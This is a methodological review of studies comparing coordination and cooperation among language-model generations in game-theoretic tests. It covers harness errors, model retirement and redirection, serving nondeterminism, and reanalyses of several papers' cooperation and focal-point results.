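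The gap between models also depended on the settings. With messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Gemma 4 31B by 8.7 percentage points on coordination. Without messages, the two were almost equal, with Gemini at 5.3% and Gemma at 3.8%, a lead of 1.5 points.

### Empty answers that became moves

Pechon-Elkins and Chun provide the best-documented case of a faulty harness. They collected 1,855 games among seven models in February 2026 and published a first analysis, but later checked it against the raw transcripts and withdrew several of its main results.

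The harness had allowed each reply 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Models that reason at length often used up the limit before giving an answer. The harness did not report a failure, but filled in a move. The share of moves affected was highest for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot:

| Game | Move recorded when no usable answer came | Share of Kimi K2's moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
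| Claiming game | Claim the number 1 | 99.5% |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% |
| Auction | Bid half of the item's value | 89% |

In the claiming game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim wins points, but a player who bluffs can lose points if the other player challenges. GPT-5-mini failed to answer in 86% of its turns in this game.

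The substituted moves looked like strategies. Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% over 15 rounds, so it appeared to cooperate at first and then turn on its partners. The first version of the paper described this as "strategic defection timing". In the auction, the substituted bid was half the item's value, which is the best strategy in theory, so a model that failed to answer appeared to bid perfectly. In the claiming game, even models that had answered every time had distorted ratings, which rose by 43 to 176 points because of easy wins against opponents whose moves the harness had filled in.

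The first version's main finding was a trade-off between two abilities. Models that did well in the claiming game seemed to be bad at judging a partner's confidence, with a correlation of −0.95. Once Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the invalid data, only four models had usable scores for both abilities. The correlation among them was −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to +0.85, so the data can't show whether the trade-off exists.

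They also withdrew a claim that bluffing had converged to within 4% of the theoretical rate. The theoretical rate came from payoffs that the software did not use, and much of the convergence came from substituted claims of 1, which never count as bluffs. They had also described the prisoner's dilemma incorrectly, writing that games ended at random between rounds 7 and 15 and that players knew the upper limit. Every game actually lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt contained no information about when it would end, so the prediction for players who know the last round did not apply.

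The word-matching game failed in a different way. The harness recorded stray text from cut-off replies as moves, and 35.7% of recorded moves were artefacts of this kind. Players matched on the word "word" in 62 games, making it the second most common matching answer. Artefacts could therefore create matches as well as prevent them. In the 264 games where the harness read every move correctly, 99.6% of pairs matched, 63% of them in the first round. Short games have fewer moves to misread, so this subset may slightly overstate how well the models did, but the game is clearly too easy to separate them. The ratings couldn't have separated them anyway, because both players always received the same score and the rating system treated every game as a draw.

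Another error reversed a result about prompt wording. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the claiming game in three ways: as a story, in formal language and as a bare list of payoffs. The first version wrongly reported that bluffing disappeared in the last two, because the analysis read a field that those prompts left empty and recorded the missing data as zero. The table gives the corrected bluffing rates, as a share of the turns in which a player held a 1, 2 or 3.

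| Description | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Formal | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Bare payoffs | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The wording made almost no difference to Claude Haiku's bluff rate but multiplied GPT-4o-mini's by about eight. GPT-4o-mini bluffed far less than Claude Haiku in the story version and slightly more in the other two, which is another case where the prompt's effect depended on the model. The cause is uncertain. Only the story used the word "bluff", and only the other versions showed the range of legal claims in every round. Each rate comes from ten games and measures bluffs rather than matches.

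### Why trends are especially exposed

A token limit does more harm to comparisons when some models lose a larger share of their answers to it than others. Newer models tend to reason at greater length, so a limit that older models never reached can cut off newer models' answers. The audit includes an older and a newer small model from both Google and OpenAI, and the table gives the share of their recorded moves that were valid.

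| Model | Claiming game | Prisoner's dilemma | Word matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 77% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14% | 99% | 97% |

With low numbers in the claiming game, the harness recorded similar bluffing rates for GPT-4o-mini (11%) and GPT-5-mini (13%). This similarity came from the harness. The published counts imply that GPT-5-mini bluffed in about 85% of the low-number turns it actually answered, although there were fewer than 100 of these and they may not be typical.

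In a matching game, substituted moves could be mistaken for skill. At Kimi K2's substitution rate of 99.5%, two copies would appear to match at least 99% of the time.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2, always answered within the same limit. Comparing the two would mostly show that the newer model had started to answer, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn against interpreting the difference as a change in ability.

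Newer models may not accept the settings used to test older ones. Tessera and colleagues could disable reasoning in Gemma 4 31B, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's interface only allowed them to reduce it. GPT-5.6 Luna ran only at its default temperature. A tester who started a series with non-reasoning models at temperature 0 might be unable to test some later models under the same conditions.

Keeping the harness unchanged doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A limit of 1,024 tokens leaves GPT-4o-mini ample room to answer but often leaves Kimi K2 none. Raising the limit only for newer models lets them answer, but it also gives them more room to reason, so a higher score could come from either change. The cleanest fix would be to rerun the whole series with a higher limit for every model, but that is no longer possible for this set because OpenAI has retired GPT-4o-mini.

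## What happens to the record when the tested models are withdrawn?

The games that Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected in February 2026 can no longer be rerun in full, because Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. OpenAI has announced the retirement of GPT-4o mini but plans to keep it running until 14 January 2027.

Later testers can lose access to a tested model in three ways:

- The provider retires it, and requests to it fail.
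- Its name keeps working but leads to a different model.
- The snapshot stays the same but answers differently, because the provider has changed the hardware, software or settings it runs on.

A failed request is obvious, but if a model's name is redirected to another model, or the way the model is served changes, the answers still look ordinary. A tester may then mistake a difference in results for a change in ability.

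### Deprecation, shutdown and forwarding

OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced a shutdown. Researchers can still rerun old tests on the model until the shutdown date, after which the standard API (the interface through which programs send prompts) rejects requests for it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* calls this final state "retired". Google now forwards requests for some old models to newer ones, which keeps customers' software running but changes which model answers.

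Many studies of coordination and cooperation used models that have been withdrawn or soon will be. The table shows the models' status on 5 December 2026. The information about the forwarding of Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from Google's latest notes, as collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

| Model | Tested by | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flint Ashery and colleagues; Robinson and Burden | Retired 28 October 2025 |
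| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Maini and colleagues; Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Shut down 1 June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ballestero and colleagues; Davidson and colleagues | Retired 15 June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Sinishaw and colleagues | Requests go to Gemini 3.6 Flash since 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hasan and BusiReddyGari; Ye and colleagues; Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Requests go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since 1 December 2026 |
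| o3 | Davidson and colleagues | Shuts down 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 mini | Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Shuts down 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Davidson and colleagues | Shut down 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Shuts down 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hasan and BusiReddyGari | Retires 22 January 2027 |

These dates apply to the companies' own services. Amazon Bedrock, for instance, sets its own retirement schedule for the Claude models it hosts, so a few models may stay available longer elsewhere.

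Developers sometimes give little notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but it announced the end of GPT-4o mini only three months ahead and gave no reason on its schedule for the shorter notice. Anthropic promises 60 days. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began forwarding requests for it to a successor. A team that tested new models once a year would probably miss a model available so briefly.

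### How much published research is exposed

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) made the widest count in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*. They used a language model to list every model that researchers had run in each of 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics. They checked the results by hand for 100 papers and found them 94.6% accurate. They then looked up the retirement dates of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

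In all, 20,575 papers used at least one closed model (one whose weights are not public) from these companies. By 24 June 2026:

- 14,723 of them (71.6%) had used at least one version that its provider had since deprecated.
- 7,067 (34.3%) had used at least one version that its provider had already shut down.
- For 1,348 (6.6%), every such model had gone.

The 34.3% figure is already out of date, because GPT-4 alone appears in 6,513 of the papers and OpenAI's last GPT-4 snapshots were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. Once they shut down, nobody can rerun Akata and colleagues' GPT-4 games through OpenAI.

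Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. For most of the others, Dong and colleagues used the retirement dates of the model family. They describe their totals as lower bounds, since a name like "ChatGPT" can't be tied to a dated version. But the method could also overcount. By June 2026, OpenAI had deprecated one of three dated GPT-4o snapshots, so a paper that says only "GPT-4o" may or may not have used a deprecated model. Some papers used a closed model only for a side task, such as labelling data, and their main results may not depend on it.

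In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 41.6% of these, the model had retired before the paper appeared or was due to retire within two years of publication. A third of the 172 papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after its retirement. Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, the second most common model, as having no retirement date. OpenAI has since announced one, so the true share is higher.

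Both counts measure exposure to model retirement, not failed attempts to repeat a study. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) did attempt to repeat studies, starting with 85 from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to come with complete files, and the team could get the files to run for only five of those. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible. Dong and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as a failure to reproduce any of 85 studies, because most of the 85 were never tested.

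Of the 18 studies, six had incomplete files, six had conflicts between software versions and five depended on deprecated models. Researchers can sometimes fix the first two problems, for instance by asking the original authors for a missing script, though Angermeir and colleagues deliberately didn't ask. When a closed model has been withdrawn, only its provider can restore it.

### A name that leads to another model

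Two of the attempted reproductions show why an exact snapshot matters. One study reported that "GPT-4" correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. It didn't specify a snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues used the one from June 2023. In 15 runs, they got a 95% interval of 45.6% to 55.3%. The other study tested a technique for improving code summaries with an unspecified version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When rerun on a January 2024 snapshot, the technique did worse than the baseline for Python and PHP, reversing the original result. A difference between snapshots could explain both results, but so could another difference in the set-up, and there is no way to tell without the original snapshot.

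Even an exact model name does not always identify the model being tested. Anyone who repeats Sinishaw and colleagues' games today under the name Gemini 3.5 Flash will be testing Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the scores are lower, the original near-perfect results may seem to have failed to replicate. Anyone who compares the two models to look for progress will measure the same model twice and find no improvement.

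Forwarding can also cross product lines. According to Releasebot, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a test of "Pro" models would silently switch to a "Flash" model. Preview models are even less stable. In March 2026, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Google announced all of these changes. An unannounced change would be much harder to detect. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that results had become less consistent although the settings, including a temperature of 0, hadn't changed since April. The developer asked whether Google had swapped the model and whether any model name was guaranteed to always refer to the same model. The post doesn't show that Google changed anything, but the developer had no way to find out except by asking.

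### The same snapshot can answer differently

A fixed snapshot can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, which should in principle prevent this. Computers round the results of the many calculations behind each token, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the system is processing at the same time. These rounding differences rarely matter when one token is much more likely than the rest, but they can change the answer when two are almost tied, as is likely in pure matching games.

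If a model slightly prefers A but rounding tips 10% of its replies to B, two copies will match 82% of the time. On a perfectly consistent system, the same model would always answer A and the copies would match 100% of the time, so the match rate can change even when the model hasn't. If new hardware tips every reply to B, the copies will also match 100% of the time, and the match rate won't show that every answer has changed.

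Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how much answers vary between identical requests. The study sent each request two to five times to eight open-weight models on one commercial host, asking them to list the rules and conditions in a piece of text. Sarkar scored each pair of replies by dividing the number of items in both lists by the number in either. Model averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. For 72% of the combinations of model and text, at least two replies listed different items.

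These figures don't isolate the effect of serving, because ordinary random sampling may account for much of the variation. Sarkar also couldn't verify which weights the host was running, and points out that an unannounced update would have looked like randomness. Someone testing coordination could learn more by repeating a few prompts several times a day on several days. If answers vary more between days than within a day, the provider has probably changed something.

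Providers are also removing settings that earlier tests relied on. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Earlier versions still accept a temperature, except for the newest Claude models. Google deprecated its own temperature setting in July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 is still available, but testers who want to repeat Ye and colleagues' low-temperature runs through Anthropic's API must use an older version of it.

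### Errors that can no longer be fixed

Withdrawing models is a bigger problem for measuring a trend than for a single result. The early points in a trend come from the models most likely to have been withdrawn, and often from a time when testers knew less about what could go wrong. If researchers later find a flaw in a prompt or harness, they can retest the new models but not the withdrawn ones. They must then either compare corrected scores with uncorrected ones or keep the flaw in place for every model.

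In Sarkar's study, the host withdrew four of the eight models on 15 July 2026, about a month after measurements ended on 11 June. By 17 August, ten of the 15 models named in the study were gone, including a DeepSeek model that had produced no usable answer in 27 recorded attempts. Sarkar had at first concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, were inaccessible, but later noticed that the test software timed out after 60 seconds and recorded any slower reply as a failed connection. A model that reasons at length could easily take longer than that. Sarkar dropped the claim but could not establish why the DeepSeek model had failed, because the host had already withdrawn it.

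A similar flaw in a coordination test could leave even the direction of a trend unknown. Suppose copies of an older model played 100 matching games, and the harness cut off at least one reply in 30 of them. The copies matched in 56 of the other 70, so with complete replies they could have matched in anywhere from 56 to 86 of the 100 games. If copies of a newer model match in 75 of 100, the change could be anything from a gain of 19 points to a loss of 11. A tester can narrow this range by rerunning the games with a higher limit, but only while the older model is available.

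Researchers also can't add a missing control after a model is withdrawn. Sinishaw and colleagues can still add a "pick" condition for their open-weight models, but not for Gemini 3.5 Flash, because Google no longer serves it. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's one-round message condition on Gemini 2.5 Flash lacked a separate planning prompt, and no one can now use the Gemini API to rerun it with one.

### Why providers retire models, and what they keep

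Providers retire models mainly because running them takes up computing capacity. Anthropic says it needs that capacity for new releases, and its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with the number kept available. Google also cited capacity when it closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users on 18 September 2026. It said it would keep serving them "until further notice", but about six weeks later it announced the end of 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. OpenAI says only that it retires older models as it launches safer and more capable ones.

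Storing a model is much cheaper than serving it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi knew of no comparable promise from other AI companies when writing *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, and OpenAI's deprecation page contains none.

Outsiders can't use most of what Anthropic preserves. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, and it hopes to make past models public again "at some point". The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and researchers can request API access. Anthropic intends to approve these requests liberally but does not promise the same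 for other models. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running for a customer after its shutdown date. Developers have to arrange this with its sales team, and it may cost more than a small research group can afford.

### What can stand in for a retired model

Saving transcripts is the easiest protection, and every study can do it. Transcripts allow later researchers to correct reading errors, try another scoring rule or check which answer the copies agreed on. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could identify the moves that their harness had invented only because they had kept the raw replies. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could redo most of the analysis after the models had gone, but had to leave one model out of part of it, having tested that model before starting to save raw outputs. But a transcript contains only answers to the prompts sent at the time, so it can't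 show how the model would have answered a better prompt.

A substitute model can answer new prompts, but its answers may differ from the original's. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, looked for open-weight substitutes in nine text-labelling tasks. Whenever a closed model did best, they found at least one open-weight model whose performance was not detectably different. That is encouraging for labelling, where a substitute only has to be about as accurate as the original. But the models may still have differed by a few points, because samples of 100 to 200 documents, which they say are usually enough, could be too small to detect a gap of that size.

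Coordination is more demanding because there is often no correct answer. If copies of a retired model nearly always said "7" and copies of its substitute nearly always said "3", each model's copies could match one another equally often, but the two models would rarely match each other. The substitute may also respond differently to a corrected prompt. For example, a tester who used DeepSeek V3.2 to estimate how Ye and colleagues' change of persona format would affect GPT-5.2 would have missed almost all of the effect. A substitute is credible only if researchers compared it with the original on the same games, controls and rewordings while both were available. The replacements that providers recommend are unsuitable. OpenAI suggests replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna, a new model, but measuring the trend requires an old one.

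Open weights are a stronger remedy, because no provider can withdraw a copy that researchers have already downloaded. All eight of Sarkar's models were open-weight, so anyone can still run Gemma 3 12B, for example, even though its host withdrew it. A local copy may not behave exactly like the hosted one, since hosts choose their own software and numerical precision, so researchers need to save their own set-up along with the weights. Some open-weight models are also too large for an ordinary computer, such as Mistral Large 3, which Sarkar tested and which has 675 billion parameters. A trend among open-weight models may not hold for the strongest closed ones, but open-weight models can still serve as anchors, the fixed models that testers rerun in every round.

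Longer access would be the best remedy for closed models. Most coordination tests are small (Pechon-Elkins and Chun's data set was 1,855 games), so researchers could rerun many of them if a provider reloaded each old model for a few days a year. No provider has promised this. Researchers have until 14 January 2027 to run any missing controls on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, and until 22 January for Claude Opus 4.5.

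## What do the existing comparisons across model generations show?

Many older models have been withdrawn, so much of the evidence for a trend has to come from comparisons researchers have already made. Few such comparisons exist, and most track cooperation. Affonso reports the most striking result, a steep fall in cooperation among OpenAI's models and a steep rise among Google's.

### Twenty-five models and 38 games

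Affonso tested models from seven developers. Each prompt included the rules, the results of all earlier rounds and the total number of rounds, which was ten in most games. Affonso labelled the actions with neutral letters such as J and F, and varied both the letters and their order. Every model ran at temperature 1.

Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, their own copies and scripted opponents, with five trials of each combination. The other nine, including the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, played only the scripted opponents, supposedly once each.

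Affonso concludes from the narrow range of coordination scores (0.62 to 0.85) that models "converge" on coordination. Cooperation varied far more, and Affonso argues that it shifts unpredictably between generations. In the published sequences, OpenAI's cooperation rate falls from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rises from 8.3% to 56.8%.

### What the coordination score measures

Affonso's coordination score is the share of rounds across six games in which the two players' choices matched. Two of the games are versions of the battle of the sexes, two are stag hunts, and one is a focal-point game. The sixth is matching pennies, where the players have opposed interests and would match half the time if both played perfectly.

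Better play in matching pennies can therefore lower the coordination score. If each game counts equally, a pair that matches in 80% of its matching pennies rounds instead of 50% gains 5 points on the six-game average. That is about the standard deviation across all 25 models, which is 4 to 5 points according to Affonso's figures. Chicken, a true anti-coordination game, is in a separate "risk" category, so the coordination score includes no game in which both players gain by differing. There was also no "pick" condition to reveal a shared bias.

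The visible history matters even more, because it lets players coordinate without predicting anything about each other. Suppose two players in a two-option game toss coins until they match, then repeat the choice that matched. Over ten rounds, they will match nine times on average. If they did this in five of the games and matched half the time in matching pennies, their average match rate would be 0.83, close to the top of the range that Affonso found.

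The nine frontier models instead played coordination games against scripts that always chose A, always chose B, or alternated. A model that guesses in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move will match the first two scripts 95% of the time and the alternating one 5% of the time, for an average of 65%. The same rule would earn 95% against any partner that settled on one option. Comparing a frontier model's score with a cheaper model's therefore confounds differences between the models with differences between their opponents.

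The claim of convergence is also weaker than it sounds. Affonso bases it on the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 0.06 for coordination. But random play in a two-option game already scores 0.5, and the models score between 0.12 and 0.35 above that, nearly a threefold difference. Affonso also uses "converge" to mean that the models resemble one another. The paper does not show whether they have grown more alike in coordination, because its analysis of generations covers only cooperation.

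### Did OpenAI's models become less cooperative?

OpenAI's published sequence runs from GPT-4o Mini through GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 Nano. It therefore switches between two sizes. The supplement makes it possible to separate the product lines:

| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest model first |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
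| OpenAI, no size label | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% |

The decline among OpenAI's small models remains after this split, but its larger models don't follow the same pattern. Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.3 shows a steep fall, but comparing it with GPT-5.4 shows no clear change. Google's Pro and Flash lines also move in opposite directions. Affonso cites Gemini 3 Pro's rate as confirmation that Google's models had become more cooperative, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less.

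The paper incorrectly warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". Defection rose from 49.7% to 93.7%, so it less than doubled. The factor of 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by GPT-5 Nano's.

Partners complicate the comparison, because most models cooperate more with those who cooperate. Let *q* be the share of rounds in which the partner has just cooperated. A model's cooperation rate after the first round is then

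*q* × (its rate after cooperation) + (1 − *q*) × (its rate after defection).

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative, since Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5%. However, Opus played only against scripted opponents, and *q*, the share of later rounds that followed an opponent's cooperation, was 72% for Opus and 50% for Haiku. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5.1% after its opponent defected. With Opus's *q*, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51% of later rounds instead of 37%, which would cut the gap from 32 points to 17. This correction is rough because it ignores everything before the last move.

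Partners' behavior does not explain the fall in cooperation across OpenAI's Mini models, because the newest model cooperated less than the earlier two whether its partner had cooperated or defected. From oldest to newest, the three models cooperated 67%, 63% and 11% of the time after a partner cooperated, and 18%, 6% and 3% after a defection. Google's Flash models became far more likely to cooperate after a partner cooperated (13%, 54% and 84%), but the newest almost never cooperated after a defection (6%, 11% and 0.3%).

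Affonso's tests of three pairs of models with and without thinking don't support the idea that more reasoning before answering explains OpenAI's decline. Thinking made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. Reasoning is a candidate explanation because the cut-off replies that Pechon-Elkins and Chun found suggest that GPT-5 Mini does reason, although Affonso lists it as a model without thinking.

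The fall is therefore probably real for these small models under this prompt. Affonso planned tests with different cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them at scale, so it is unknown whether the fall holds under other prompts. The fall also doesn't show that coordination declined, because two copies choosing independently would match 50% of the time at GPT-4o Mini's rate and 97% of the time at GPT-5 Nano's.

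### Trial counts that don't add up

The paper reports 54,560 trials for the 16 cheaper models and about 3,300 for the nine frontier models, but a total of only 51,906. The supplement's counts for individual models add up to that total, with 47,969 trials for the cheaper models and 3,937 for the frontier models.

The larger figure, 54,560, appears to be the number of trials planned. Sixteen models form 136 pairings, counting each model paired with itself, and five trials of each of 38 games per pairing make 25,840 trials. The remaining 28,720 divide exactly into 359 scripted match-ups per model, with five trials each. One trial of each match-up for nine frontier models would make 3,231, close to the stated 3,300. If these were the planned numbers, Affonso collected about 88% of the planned trials for the cheaper models and more than planned for the frontier ones.

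The counts are also uneven. A complete design would give each of the 16 models the same number of trials, but the supplement lists 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and only 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Between these two, the counts fall by about 200 per model on average, close to the 190 trials that one pairing should produce. The most likely explanation is that the table counts each match for only one of its two players.

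That would matter only if the cooperation rates use the same records, which they may, since the number of cooperation trials falls in nearly the same order. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate would then cover games against all 15 other models, while Qwen's would cover only games against its own copies and the scripts. Affonso says the comparisons between generations use consistent opponents, but in that case they would not.

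Affonso has published every choice, labelled by round and opponent, so other researchers should be able to settle this. They should also be able to isolate the first rounds of self-play, when there is no history to copy. Five trials in each of the five games other than matching pennies would give 25 first rounds per model, enough to estimate a match rate to within about 20 percentage points. For a better estimate, researchers could pool a model's first choices against all its opponents, whose moves it has not yet seen, and calculate how often two copies would match. This would work even for the frontier models, which never played their own copies, though there would be few choices per game. In games of pure matching, the analysis would also have to account for which letters each player saw and in what order.

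### A second comparison of cooperation

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, gave the same 20-round prisoner's dilemma to an older generation of models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and a newer one (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). The models played scripted partners, either generous or exploitative. Before the game, each model read that its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. After each round, it saw a picture of the partner's face, which in some conditions showed emotions such as joy, regret or anger.

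Each older model played 702 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 56.8% for Claude 3.5, with Gemini 2.0 Flash in between. In Affonso's study, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only 8.3% of the time. The partners' behaviour can't explain this difference, because in Affonso's games the model cooperated in only 12.5% of rounds even after its partner had cooperated. The cause must be something else, such as the instructions, the faces or the choice of games. Google's rise is measured from that 8.3%, so a different test of the same models could have shown a much smaller rise.

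De Melo and colleagues also included a harmony game, in which cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. The newer models cooperated almost uniformly, while the older ones often failed to. This suggests that the newer models respond better to payoffs, which could change their scores in a stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma even if they were no better at predicting a partner.

This comparison is better controlled than Affonso's because both generations were given the same game, scripts and instructions. De Melo and colleagues call the groups "non-reasoning" and "reasoning" models, but acknowledge that the models also differ in training data, scale and safety tuning. The comparison can therefore show that behaviour changed between generations, but not that reasoning caused the change.

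### Focal points in Llama and Qwen

Aharon and colleagues measured coordination more directly. They gave more than 20 models the 28 multiple-choice questions that people had answered in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with the same "pick", "guess" and "coordinate" instructions. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options.

The main analysis pools seven open-weight models. They agreed with one another more than people did when merely picking an option. When trying to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but worse on the Nottingham ones. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People converged on Florida, while the models mostly chose whichever option was listed first. When a prompt recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, nearly all the models chose Ontario,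 the only one outside the United States.

The appendix gives separate scores for three Llama models with 70 billion parameters (versions 3, 3.1 and 3.3) and two Qwen models with 72 billion (versions 2 and 2.5). On this scale, random choice scores 1, and perfect matching scores 5 when there are five options.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
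| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The instruction to coordinate raised people's scores by 0.7 to 1.0 but raised neither model family's by more than 0.3. The appendix also says that people still beat models of a single family on the Nottingham questions, but its own table shows a higher score for Llama than for people.

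Three option orders are too few to cancel out a preference for the first option. Each of a model's 90 answers to a question shares its order with 29 of the others. If the model always chose the first option, each answer would match all 29 of those and about one in five of the remaining 60, or 46% overall. That gives an index score of 2.3, higher than people achieved when trying to coordinate. This calculation assumes that Aharon and colleagues pooled the 90 answers before calculating the index, as their description suggests. If they did, some of the scores in the table could come largely from the position of the options.

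These scores can't show a trend within either family, because Aharon and colleagues pooled the versions before calculating them. If Llama 3 always gave one answer and Llama 3.3 always gave another, each would match its own copies perfectly, but answers from the combined pool would match only about half the time. Aharon and colleagues also report that using models from one family raises agreement. Part of that increase is arithmetic, since similar models give less varied answers, and less varied answers match more often.

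The appendix does include results for individual versions and sizes, but only as charts, without analysis. Some of the models are well suited to a comparison between generations:

- Llama 3 and 3.1 at 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 at 70 billion.
- Qwen 2 and 2.5 at 0.5, 7 and 72 billion.

The models in each set are roughly the same size, and their weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can rerun them with more option orders. Aharon and colleagues used each model's default temperature, so a rerun should also set one temperature for all versions. These models all date from 2024, so even a rerun would cover less than a year of progress. The appendix also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but its chart appears to combine them with GPT-5.4. It may be possible to separate the two Gemini models using the released results.

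### Reasoning and size

Newer models usually reason more, but more reasoning did not clearly help in these tests. Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at low, medium and high reasoning levels. Higher levels sometimes made the model worse at coordinating. Given a list of years that included 2000, people often chose 2000 when guessing a partner's answer. At high reasoning, when told to think like someone from Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. Long reasoning can produce so many plausible focal points that copies of a model are no more likely to choose the same one.

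Size had a clearer effect in a bargaining game. Without communicating, two players each assign several discs on a board to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value; if not, both lose a fifth of it. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B with recorded human choices. With the standard prompt, the model averaged about 28.5 points at either size, but the human partner's average rose from 18.8 with the smaller model to 32.0 with the larger. The two models belong to the same release, so a similar gap between an old small model and a new large one would not be evidence of progress between generations.

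Sinishaw and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size in their one-round games. Gemma 3 4B and the similarly sized Gemma 4 e4B had the same average two-player score, 0.23.

### Older and newer models in a controlled test

Ballestero and colleagues did not set out to study generations, but they tested some older and newer models from the same developers. Their one-round questions leave no history to copy, and the "pick" and "diverge" conditions are available for every model. These are the rates at which copies agreed:

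| Comparison | Pick | Coordinate | Diverge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 to 0.61 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.42 to 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 to 0.89 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.28 to 0.26 |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 0.54 to 0.57 | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.39 to 0.14 |
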